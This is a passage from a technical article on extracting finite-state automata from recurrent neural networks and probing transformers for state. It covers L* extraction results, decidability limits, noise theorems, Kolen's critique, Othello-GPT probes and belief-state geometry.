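If the first split had also separated 0.2 from 0.4 on the other unit, the comparison would have found the error. On reading 0, the network moves from R2 back to R0, whose region is paired with A, while the DFA stays in B. Running the network on 10 shows that the DFA is wrong, so L* receives 10 as a counterexample.

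Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer than the later ones. It usually cuts the space along the ten units where the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions. They also give the teacher one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, to check against every proposed DFA. In a 2022 extended version of the work, they suggest testing a small number of random strings, such as 100, when no such pair is available.

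### Why the states are justified but the agreement is not proof

L* separates two prefixes only after finding a suffix that makes the network accept one and reject the other. Every pair of states in the final DFA therefore has two strings that show why the states must differ. The DFA can't have more states than the network's behaviour requires, whereas a bad grid or clustering can produce extra states that survive minimisation. Similar pairs of strings justify the splits of the hidden space.

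This rules out unnecessary states, but states may still be missing, as in the two-unit example. States were also missing in one of Weiss and colleagues' experiments, where the teacher accepted a two-state DFA from a network trained on a five-state language. They suggest making the first split finer when random tests show that a DFA is too simple.

Their modulo-three network shows a milder version of the problem. It classified 99.94% of the development strings correctly, and the method extracted and accepted the correct three-state DFA for the language. Because the network misclassifies some strings, the DFA can't be exactly equivalent to it.

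### Results on regular languages

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two common types of recurrent network with gates that control what the hidden state keeps. They trained a separate GRU, with two layers of 100 units, on each of the seven Tomita grammars. The method recovered the correct DFA for each grammar in under two seconds.

They then generated random languages over three symbols, each with a smallest DFA of ten states, and trained nine GRUs on them. With extraction limited to 30 seconds, eight of the extracted DFAs had 10 or 11 states and the other had 155. Six of the nine runs reached the limit and returned the last DFA that L* had proposed. Even so, the DFAs agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols. In a larger set of 54 GRUs and LSTMs, which included these nine, 36 runs ended with a DFA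 for exactly the intended language.

The fixed grid did much worse on the same networks. With only two intervals per unit, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its unfinished automata often had over 60,000 states. These automata were usually right about the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. Weiss and colleagues point out that the accuracy may mean little, because there were so many boxes that each vector may have had its own.

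### Balanced parentheses

Weiss and colleagues also tried a language that no DFA can recognise. Its strings consist of letters and parentheses, and every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. A machine for this language has to track how many parentheses are open, and this number has no limit. Each DFA that L* proposed handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample typically led to a DFA that handled one more level.

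They compared their teacher with one that tested random strings, up to 1,000 of each length, and gave both 400 seconds:

| Network | Teacher | Greatest depth | Agreement on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | hidden-state partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | hidden-state partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

For the GRU, the partition produced ten counterexamples, each in 11 seconds or less. Random testing took 33 seconds to find its second counterexample and never found a third. Random strings seldom have deeply nested, balanced parentheses, so they rarely test the part that the DFA has yet to learn. K-means clustering with up to 100 clusters gave automata that roughly followed the rule to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

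One of the ten counterexamples exposed a mistake in the network itself. The GRU accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses, although it had correctly classified all of its training strings, of which there were more than 44,000.

### The automaton of the network and the automaton of the language

Mistakes like this turned out to be common. Weiss and colleagues trained three more networks on regular languages until they classified every training and test string correctly, with 2,000 test strings for each language. They then ran the extraction for 400 seconds:

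| Language | Example of a string the network wrongly accepted | Largest DFA reported | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 states | close to chance on training strings |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | aca11 | 118 states | 100% on training strings, over 99.9% on random ones |
| Lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | an unclosed list ending in two commas | 441 states | 100% on training and random strings |

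The email network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Once L* had proposed a DFA, the method found this counterexample in less than two seconds. A random search found none in 400 seconds beyond the example it started with. The test strings had not revealed the problem, presumably because they came from the same generator as the training strings. That generator made some of its negative examples by altering a few characters of valid addresses, and a network can learn to reject those without learning what makes an address valid.

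In the digits experiment, L* proposed the correct DFA for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. The teacher did not accept it, and 85 seconds later found that the network accepts aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. After this counterexample, L* moved from the intended language towards the one the network had learned.

An extracted automaton should be judged against the network's answers, even when a simpler automaton fits the training task, because predicting what the network will do requires reproducing its errors.

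### Small mistakes and large automata

An automaton that reproduces even a few of a network's errors can be surprisingly large. Suppose a network counts modulo three except on one string of 20 symbols. The smallest DFA that matches it has 24 states. Three count, and the other 21 represent the prefixes of the exceptional string, from ε to the whole string, because the DFA has to track whether the exception can still occur.

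L* assumes that every answer is correct, so it cannot dismiss such an error as noise, and each isolated mistake it finds can lead to more states. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the DFA much larger without improving it elsewhere, so their teacher returns the shortest one available. _Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise_ (2023) studies this weakness.

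The number of membership queries also rises quickly with the size of the DFA. The email alphabet has 38 characters, so by the kn² estimate a DFA with 134 states could need about 680,000 queries. When a network has failed to learn a simple rule, extraction usually finds several counterexamples within seconds, the DFA grows, and the run times out. This quickly shows that the network is wrong, but it doesn't give a readable account of what the network does instead, and the 134-state email DFA was both large and inaccurate.

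### Can any algorithm answer equivalence queries exactly?

For some classes of network, no algorithm can decide whether a network is equivalent to a given automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared probabilistic automata, which have probabilities on their arrows, with networks that work as language models. These networks weight each string by multiplying the probabilities of its successive symbols. They use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and calculate with unlimited precision.

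Such a network can run any computer program, because a single number with unlimited digits can store as much data as the program needs. Marzouk and de la Higuera use this to build a network that runs a given program. One unit stays at 0 until the program halts. The only symbol is a, and while that unit is 0, the network gives probability ½ to another a and ½ to the end of the string, so a string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

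A one-state automaton can assign exactly the same probabilities. It is equivalent to the network if and only if the program never halts. A general algorithm for checking equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

Checking equivalence only up to a given string length is decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. If the probabilities the network assigns to all strings sum to one, an algorithm can decide whether any string's probability differs between the two models by more than some amount c. It lists strings until each model has less than c of its probability left, since no remaining string can then differ by more than c. With a limit on length, however, this problem is NP-hard, even for LSTMs, GRUs and networks of finite precision.

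Weiss and colleagues studied networks that accept or reject strings. The closest match in these results is a language model that accepts a string when the string's weight reaches a cut-off. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether an algorithm can decide if such a network is equivalent to a given DFA. For ReLU networks with unlimited precision, the answer seems to be no, because their paper also shows that no algorithm can always decide whether the network and a DFA accept any string in common. If the DFA accepts every string, this problem becomes whether the network accepts any string at all, and it accepts none exactly when it is equivalent to a DFA that rejects every string.

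These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult. A particular trained network may be easy to check, but no method can give exact answers for every network in these classes.

### Probably approximately correct automata

Random testing gives a weaker guarantee. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares exact learning from equivalence queries with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where the result is very likely to be wrong on only a small share of strings. If a DFA disagrees with the network on at least 1% of strings, the chance that 299 random strings all miss the disagreement is below 5%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. Each equivalence query is another chance to accept a bad DFA, so the samples must grow to keep the total risk below 5%. Mayr and Yovine applied this approach to neural networks in 2018. It uses only the network's answers, so it also works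 on a transformer or a network whose hidden states are inaccessible. But the 1% is measured on the distribution that supplies the test strings. A DFA that handles parentheses only to depth 2 could pass on uniformly random strings, although the one extracted from the GRU disagreed with the network on 13% of the training strings. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) proposes also giving the learner a reference language model, so that it can draw strings from a more relevant distribution.

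### Weighted automata

A language model gives probabilities where a DFA gives only yes or no, so researchers have adapted L* to weighted automata, which have numbers on their arrows. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) fills the table with conditional probabilities and allows for noise by treating two entries as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. The result is still a finite-state machine, with one current state at a time. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono and colleagues, 2020) extracts a more general kind of weighted automaton. It uses regression on the network's hidden states to decide which possible counterexamples to try first, though Marzouk and de la Higuera note that this has no theoretical guarantee. In the general kind, as Marzouk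 defines it, the configuration is a vector of n real numbers, and each symbol multiplies it by a matrix. Such an automaton "with n states" can have infinitely many configurations, so extracting one does not show that the network has a finite set of states.

### Later extensions

Other work avoids equivalence queries or looks for something other than a DFA. Merrill and Tsilivis designed their state-merging method partly to avoid equivalence queries, which can take a lot of computation. They also suggest that a finite automaton with added counters may suit LSTMs better than a DFA, because LSTMs can learn to count. For nested languages, Yellin and Weiss (2021) start from the series of DFAs that L* proposes. In the parentheses experiment, each DFA in the series adds a level of nesting. Their algorithm looks for this kind of pattern and turns it into a context-free grammar, a set of recursive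 rules that can describe nesting of any depth.

L* also needs a finite alphabet, because its table has a row for every state and symbol. Many recurrent networks instead read vectors of real numbers, such as sensor measurements. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract lattice automata, which can recognise languages over infinite alphabets. One arrow in such an automaton might cover every input between 0 and 1. Their method is passive, meaning it learns from a fixed collection of examples and does not choose its own queries. They compare it with an existing extraction algorithm on the Tomita grammars and propose a set of regular languages with infinite alphabets as a new benchmark.

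## When does a circuit or a network have discrete states at all?

A flip-flop physically holds a voltage, which is as continuous as the value of a hidden unit in a recurrent network. The methods for circuits can treat every flip-flop as holding a 0 or a 1 because chip designers make two ranges of voltage behave like two values. The way they do this also gives a standard for deciding whether a network has discrete states.

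### How a circuit gets bits from voltages

A typical flip-flop stores its bit in a loop of two inverters, each feeding the other. If the first inverter's output is high, the second's is low, which keeps the first one high. The opposite arrangement is just as stable. The loop also has a third balance point, with both outputs at the same middle voltage, but it is unstable because any small deviation grows until the loop reaches one of the two stable arrangements.

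Gates also repair weak signals. Suppose every gate on a one-volt chip outputs less than 0.1 volts for a 0 and more than 0.9 for a 1, but accepts anything below 0.3 as a 0 and anything above 0.7 as a 1. Noise on a wire can then shift a signal by up to 0.2 volts (the noise margin) without harm, and the next gate brings the signal back to within 0.1 volts of its ideal value. Errors therefore don't build up along a chain of gates.

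Voltages still pass through the middle range whenever a signal changes. Flip-flops don't store these intermediate voltages, because they take in new values only at a clock tick, and designers leave enough time between ticks for signals on the slowest path to settle.

*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* (Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues, 2000) applies the same idea to networks. It divides each unit's range into low, forbidden and high intervals, and gives each automaton state a separate region of hidden vectors. A network behaves as an FSM if it meets the condition for recovery at every point in these regions, not only at the points it reaches.

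The points the network reaches are scattered, and a small disturbance could move it to a point between them. The regions also include the points in between, so the next step would still lead to the right region.

### When a flip-flop fails to settle

A flip-flop needs a steady input around each tick. A signal from a push button, or from a chip with a different clock, can change at exactly the wrong moment and leave the inverter loop near its unstable middle voltage. This is metastability. If the loop starts a small distance v₀ from the middle, the distance after time t is approximately

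v(t) = v₀ e^(t/τ)

where τ depends on the circuit. Reaching a clear value at distance V takes τ ln(V/v₀), which has no upper limit because v₀ can be as close to zero as you like. With τ at 10 picoseconds and V at half a volt, a start one millivolt from the middle takes 62 picoseconds to settle, and a start one microvolt away takes 131.

If the next tick comes too soon, gates may read the same unsettled signal differently. Suppose the modulo-three circuit is in state 00 and its input x is metastable. If the gates for flip-flop a read x as 1 and the gates for b read it as 0, both flip-flops become 1. The circuit is then in state 11, which the search of its netlist proved unreachable. The proof is correct for the logic, but it assumes that x is always 0 or 1.

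Designers usually pass an outside signal through two flip-flops in a row, which gives the first one a full tick to settle. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the waiting time but never reaches zero.

### Kolen's first argument: nearby points that separate

Nobody designs a noise margin into an ordinary recurrent network. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that automata extracted from such networks may therefore be illusory. His first argument uses a network with three tanh units and no input. The network outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise.

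Kolen started the network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. All of them gave A at first and B after one step. At step 7 the points lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time. At step 10 they all gave A again, but by step 17 they were spreading along a sheet, and by step 50 they covered the whole region where the network's states stay. The greatest distance between two points grew exponentially until it reached the size of that region.

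The points in the original ball produce different later outputs, so by the definition of future-equivalence they are not one state. A smaller ball would also spread, but it would take longer. Kolen concluded that however finely an analyst partitions the space, some region will eventually appear to lead to several others without any difference in the input. The extracted machine then looks nondeterministic, even though the network is deterministic.

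This is easy to check with another of Kolen's examples, a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The output is A if the number is below ½ and B otherwise. The outputs spell out the number in binary, with A for 0 and B for 1. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary, so its first three outputs are B, A, B. Any two numbers differ in some binary digit, so no two are future-equivalent. Predicting the next k outputs requires dividing the numbers into 2ᵏ intervals, each treated as a state, so predicting one more output doubles the number of states.

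The argument proves that some networks have no finite partition that works for all time, but separation between hidden vectors rules out a finite machine only if it affects the output. Suppose a network counts modulo three perfectly and has one extra unit that follows the doubling rule but feeds into no other unit. Its hidden vectors separate just as quickly, yet the network still has exactly three classes of future-equivalent vectors, and an analyst who ignores the extra unit gets the right machine.

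Kolen's example also doesn't show that trained networks behave this way, because he set the weights himself. A network run on a computer has finitely many possible hidden vectors, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. Three 32-bit numbers allow at most 2⁹⁶ combinations, so a finite machine exists for Kolen's network too, though it may be far too large to explain anything.

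### Kolen's second argument: the observer's choice

Kolen's second argument comes from his work with Jordan Pollack on what they called the observers' paradox. In their example, an observer looks at a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. This produces alternating runs of r's and l's. At any one speed, the two runs in a turn differ in length by at most one.

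Kolen collects these pairs of runs, which he calls sentences, from wheels turning at many speeds. The resulting language contains strings such as rrrlll and rrrllll, which can be arbitrarily long. No DFA recognises it, for the same reason that no DFA recognises the strings with equally many 0s and 1s, but a context-free grammar can describe it. If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length, and describing the language requires a context-sensitive grammar because no context-free grammar can do so. The wheels are the same, so Kolen attributes the difference to the observer.

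But the unlimited dependence between runs comes from pooling many wheels. For any single wheel, using three regions instead of two changes the outputs but doesn't turn a finite machine into an infinite one. A wheel that makes an eighth of a turn between observations produces rrrrllll over and over with two equal regions. With three, it produces a different pattern that also repeats every eight observations, so it is an eight-state machine either way. A wheel that makes an irrational fraction of a turn never repeats exactly, so no finite machine produces its sequence with either two or three regions.

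The observer does affect the answer in a more limited way. A state is defined by its future outputs, so a claim about states depends on what counts as an output and when someone reads it. Anyone who sampled a chip between ticks would see patterns that are not in its transition table. For a network that accepts or rejects strings, the task has already fixed both choices. The analyst can still partition the hidden space in any way, but most partitions will fail the condition for recovery. (The philosophical claim that any system implements any automaton goes much further than this.)

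### What noise rules out

One reply to Kolen's first argument is that physical systems are noisy, and a noisy system can't rely on arbitrarily small differences. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the smallest DFA for the task. Carrasco and colleagues explain that this applies to networks that remain correct when bounded noise disturbs their states. In such networks, the regions of hidden space for different DFA states must be separate and have some volume.

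Suppose noise can move each unit's value up or down by as much as 0.1 at every step, and the network always gives the right answer. Histories that are not future-equivalent must then lead to sets of vectors that don't overlap. For a single unit with values between −1 and 1, each such set is at least 0.1 wide, even at the end of the range. At most 20 such sets fit in the range, so the network has no more than 20 states.

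With N units, the same reasoning allows up to 20ᴺ states. Noise therefore makes the number of states finite, but the machine may still be too large to read.

Casey also claimed that noisy networks can perform only finite-state computations, but his first proof of this was wrong. Maass and Orponen pointed out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that the proof assumed a bounded space has room for only finitely many separate regions. This is false if the regions can keep shrinking, like the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, and so on. In the argument above, the fixed size of the noise prevents the regions from shrinking this way. Casey gave a corrected proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998).

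Maass and Orponen also dropped the requirement that the network always be right, asking only that it give the right answer with a probability above ½ by some fixed amount. No network can be perfectly reliable under Gaussian noise, because any hidden vector can occur after any history. They proved that under almost any realistic kind of noise, however weak, such a network can recognise only regular languages. Conversely, for every regular language over two symbols, some network recognises it perfectly as long as the noise stays within some small limit.

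Unbounded noise is much more restrictive. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise can recognise only languages in which the last few symbols of a string determine whether it belongs. It can't even recognise the set of strings that begin with 0. The noise at each step makes the probabilities of the possible hidden vectors a little more alike for any two histories. If each step removes at least 1% of the difference, less than 1% of it is left after 500 symbols, and eventually the histories can't be distinguished from the hidden vector.

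Maass and Sontag's theorem rules out the modulo-three language, because adding a 0 to the start of a string changes the remainder no matter how many symbols follow. They do not discuss this language themselves.

The theorem would also apply to a clocked chip with Gaussian noise in its voltages. Chips do count, but the theorem only rules out counting reliably on strings of every length. If noise had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of flipping a bit at each tick, a chip running at a billion ticks per second would have an error about once in 3,000 years. The chip's states are discrete for any practical purpose because errors are so rare, though still possible.

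These results don't directly settle whether a trained network has discrete states. A network simulated on a computer has rounding errors but usually no random noise, so it doesn't have to ignore tiny differences. Still, chaos is generally a poor basis for reliable computation. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) proved that a broad class of chaotic systems can't robustly simulate a universal Turing machine, although some other smooth systems can.

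### Weights that keep states apart

It is possible to build a network that keeps its states apart on strings of any length. In a construction by Carrasco and colleagues, each automaton state has its own unit, as in one-hot encoding. For the modulo-three machine, each state has exactly one predecessor on each symbol, so the rule reduces to

next xᵢ = g(H(xⱼ − ½))

where j is the state that leads to i on the current symbol, H is the strength of the weights, and g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The network starts with R0's unit at 1 and the others at 0. The next table, calculated from this rule, follows the high unit and the two low units for two values of H:

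| Symbols read | High unit, H = 3 | Low units, H = 3 | High unit, H = 6 | Low units, H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.938 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.588 | 0.412 | 0.930 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.521 | 0.479 | 0.929 | 0.071 |

With H = 3 the values drift towards ½. In exact arithmetic the high unit always stays above ½, so the network classifies every string correctly, but the unit's distance from ½ eventually becomes smaller than any fixed amount of noise. With H = 6 the values settle near 0.93 and 0.07. Noise of up to 0.06 after every symbol would never push the high unit below 0.7 or a low unit above 0.3, so the network has a noise margin like a logic gate's.

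When H is below 4, repeating the rule brings every value towards ½. Above 4, ½ becomes unstable and a stable value appears on each side, as in an inverter loop, which has two stable arrangements and an unstable one between them.

In other machines, several states may lead to the same state on one symbol. The small low values of their units then add up and can push a unit that should stay low towards high. Larger weights prevent this, and Carrasco and colleagues found that the weight size their construction needs grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of states that lead to the same one.

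Omlin and Giles (*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, 1996) had developed a similar construction and proved that it gives stable states for any DFA. They tested it by building a random 100-state DFA into a network of 101 units and running it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols. Accuracy was poor when the weight strength H was low, rose sharply as H went from 5 to 6, and reached 100% above 6.3.

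### Do trained networks settle into discrete states?

Networks can be constructed to have discrete states, but training may not produce them. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested this on networks with only two hidden units so that they could map the hidden space in detail. They trained one network on each of Tomita's seven original sets of example strings.

For each network, they separated the reachable vectors that it accepts from those that it rejects, then kept splitting these regions, much as CrySSMEx does, until every transition was deterministic. If the process ends, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly. On a computer it always ends, because a finite grid stands in for the continuous space. They therefore compared the results on a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid. The network probably has a finite set of states if the automaton has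 the same number of states on both grids, and probably doesn't if the number rises steeply on the finer one.

The network trained on the modulo-three examples classified all of them correctly after 200 passes through the data. Its automaton then had 7,123 states on the coarse grid and 39,200 on the fine one. After 600 passes, the automaton had three states on both grids, a change that training error alone would not have revealed.

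For the fourth grammar, Blair and Pollack found the exact training pass at which the network came to have discrete states. After 371 passes, the analysis produced automata with up to 2,564 states. After one more pass, which moved the weights by a distance of only 0.004, it produced an automaton with four states. Two networks with almost the same weights can therefore differ in whether they have discrete states.

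Four of the seven networks eventually appeared to have finitely many states. The other three still did not after 10,000 passes, even though a small DFA fits the training examples in each case. So Kolen's concern applies to some trained networks but not to others. Blair and Pollack stress that their test gives strong evidence, not proof.

They also found that discrete states need not look like clusters. The hidden vectors of the network for the fifth grammar were scattered with no obvious grouping, yet the fine grid gave a seven-state automaton. They cite Casey's result that if a network runs an automaton robustly, the grid search of Giles and colleagues will find that automaton, provided the grid is fine enough.

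### Making the states discrete during training

A more direct solution is to make the network discrete. Networks of threshold units, which switch abruptly between two outputs, can simulate finite automata, as researchers have known since McCulloch and Pitts's work in 1943 (Siegelmann, 1996). But these networks are hard to train by gradient descent, because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the weights. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) used step functions to run their network but kept a smooth function for training.

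They described the network as clustering its own states. Kolen replied that the states cluster only at the corners of the hidden space, just as a digital circuit "clusters" its states. This is a fair description, but it also means that his first argument no longer applies, because the hidden vector is now a bit pattern and the same pattern always has the same future. His other objection was practical: good algorithms for learning regular languages already existed. He accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who only wants the extracted automaton and will throw the network away.

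Das and Mozer's *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* adds a clustering step to a standard recurrent network, which makes its hidden space discrete as training goes on. Koul and colleagues similarly used autoencoders to make the hidden space discrete after training. Casey's reasoning suggests that adding noise to the hidden state during training should also help, because the network can then reduce its errors by moving vectors with different futures further apart.

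All these methods assume that a finite set of states suits the task. If it doesn't, forcing the memory to be discrete can remove information the network needs.

### Networks that count

Some networks have states that are orderly but unlimited in number. *Representation Beyond Finite States* (Wiles, Blair and Bodén) describes networks trained to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's. After the first b, a network that has counted the a's can predict how many more b's will come and when the next string will begin.

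A network with two hidden units can count a's and match them with b's by moving its hidden state towards one point and then away from another. Each a multiplies the state's distance from the first point by about 0.775, so a longer run of a's leaves it closer to that point. The first b moves the state near the second point, and each later b multiplies its distance from that point by about 1.36. The two rates nearly cancel, since 0.775 × 1.36 is about 1.05, so the state takes roughly as many steps to move away as it took to move in. The last b moves it across the boundary into the region where the network predicts an a. The state alternates between opposite sides of the point in both phases, and networks that alternated usually generalised better than those that stayed on one side.

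Here the distance stores the count, so nearby vectors have different futures, and a partition that merged them would lose the count. If each a halved the distance, the difference between nine a's and ten would be about 0.001 of the starting distance, and each further a would halve that difference again. Any fixed amount of noise therefore sets a maximum count, as Maass and Orponen's theorem implies.

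Several networks trained on strings with n from 1 to 11 also correctly predicted strings with n = 12 and 13, and one reached n = 18. A different training method, which kept random weight changes only if they improved the predictions, produced a network that reached n = 49. Gradient descent often found a solution, lost it and found it again, because the weights for counting lie very close to values at which a point stops attracting the network's state and starts repelling it.

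Wiles and colleagues note that a DFA with about 100 states could describe the network that counted to 49. But a DFA that stored only the training lengths would have no states for longer strings, so it wouldn't explain how the network could handle them. They prefer to describe the network as approximating an unlimited counter until it runs out of precision. They view ordinary computers similarly. A computer with four gigabytes of memory is strictly an FSM with 2 to the power of 2³⁵ states, but it is more useful to treat it as a machine with unlimited memory that sometimes runs out.

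A program that runs out of memory usually stops or gives a wrong answer at a definite point, while a noisy counting network makes mistakes more often as the strings get longer. If an analyst extracts a DFA from such a network, as Weiss and colleagues did with balanced parentheses, the DFA's size will therefore depend on how long the test strings are and how many errors the analyst accepts.

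## What does a probe show about state inside a transformer?

A transformer has no designated place for its state, so most researchers first look for it in the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations.

Suppose a transformer has learned to classify strings by the modulo-three rule. To look for the remainder inside it, a researcher would:

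1. Run the transformer on many strings and record the residual-stream vector at one layer after each symbol.
2. Label each vector with the true remainder at that point, worked out from the string.
3. Train a linear probe on these pairs. For each remainder, the probe multiplies the entries of the vector by learned weights and adds them up, then answers with the remainder that has the highest total.
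4. Test the probe on new strings.

Guessing would be right a third of the time. A probe that is right 99% of the time is a candidate for the state map h. A linear probe has the advantage of being simple.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Even a linear probe can do some of the counting itself. If the vector holds only a copy of a two-symbol string, a probe can find the remainder by adding up the 1s, because zero, one and two 1s each give a different remainder. This no longer works with three symbols. If a linear probe gives the same answer at two points, it gives that answer everywhere between them. The strings 000 and 111 both have remainder 0, while 001, 010 and 100 all have remainder 1, and the average of those three lies on the line between 000 and 111. A correct linear probe would have to answer both 0 and 1 there. A probe with a hidden layer does not have this limit, so its success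 is weaker evidence about the network.

A probe may also succeed because the input reveals the state. The last event alone determines whether a turnstile is locked, so a probe could read the state from any vector that contains that event, whether or not the network had learned anything about turnstiles. Even if the network does compute the state, it may not use it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no structure for the network to represent, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe is more informative if it does much better on the real labels than on the random ones.

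Another check is to train the probe on a network with random weights, which shows how much of the state the probe can recover from the input and the architecture alone. The turnstile probe would still succeed on such a network.

Neither check shows that the network uses the state. To test this, researchers change the vector so that the probe reads a different state, run the network from there, and see whether its output changes as predicted. In the modulo-three network, changing R0 to R1 should turn an acceptance into a rejection. Changing R1 to R2 should not change the current answer, because both states reject, but should change the answer after one more 1. The second prediction is harder to test in a transformer, because later positions can attend to the original symbols, which the edit did not change.

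### The board inside Othello-GPT

The board game Othello provided an early test of this. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of moves, as tokens that named squares, and was not given the board or the rules.

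On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another version, trained only on games that began with one of three opening moves, out of a possible four, still had an error rate of just 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

The board and the player to move determine which moves are legal, so together they are the state. Li and colleagues used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The ranges below cover the eight layers.

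| Probe | Error on the untrained network | Error on the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

A probe on the untrained network avoided nearly half of the errors that come from always guessing the same answer. Compared with this baseline, the linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network, but the nonlinear probe did far better.

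To test whether the network used the board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe read a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting as errors any illegal moves predicted and any legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

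Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the network Li and colleagues had studied for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels in its best layer, compared with 75.0% when the labels were colours. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so turning it into a colour requires a reversal at every move, which a linear probe can't do. Li and colleagues had concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear because they used colour labels.

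This also simplified the edits. Adding one vector per layer in the direction the probe had learned for "mine" or "yours" reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

(The paper's own baseline is less useful. A linear probe on an untrained network scored only 34–37%, which is worse than always answering "empty" would be on the earlier data. The 71–73% that Li and colleagues found is a harder standard, and the new probe still beats it easily.)

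The edits show that the board affects the predictions, but other things may affect them too. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read every square correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the top moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the whole board correctly. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Yet editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

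A complete state model must also get the transitions right. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping that is ideally a homomorphism, which amounts to the condition for recovery. The edits tested only the next prediction, not whether an edited board leads to the correct board one move later.

### What an observer can know about a hidden state

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly, but in other settings the text often leaves the state uncertain. One example is text produced by a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process with finitely many states that moves between them at random and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. (These hidden states belong to the process that produces the text and are unrelated to the hidden state of a recurrent network.) The best the observer can do is keep a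 belief state, which is a probability for each state of the process given the symbols so far.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on text from such processes and looked for the belief states inside them. One process, called Mess3, has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. Its published probabilities are equivalent to this rule: at each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

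Bayes' rule gives the update. Let bᵢ be the present probability of state i, and let Tᵢⱼ(x) be the probability that the process, starting from state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, the new probability of state j is

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢₖ bᵢ Tᵢₖ(x)

The bottom line is the probability of seeing x at all, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Starting with no information, the rule gives these beliefs:

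| Symbols seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

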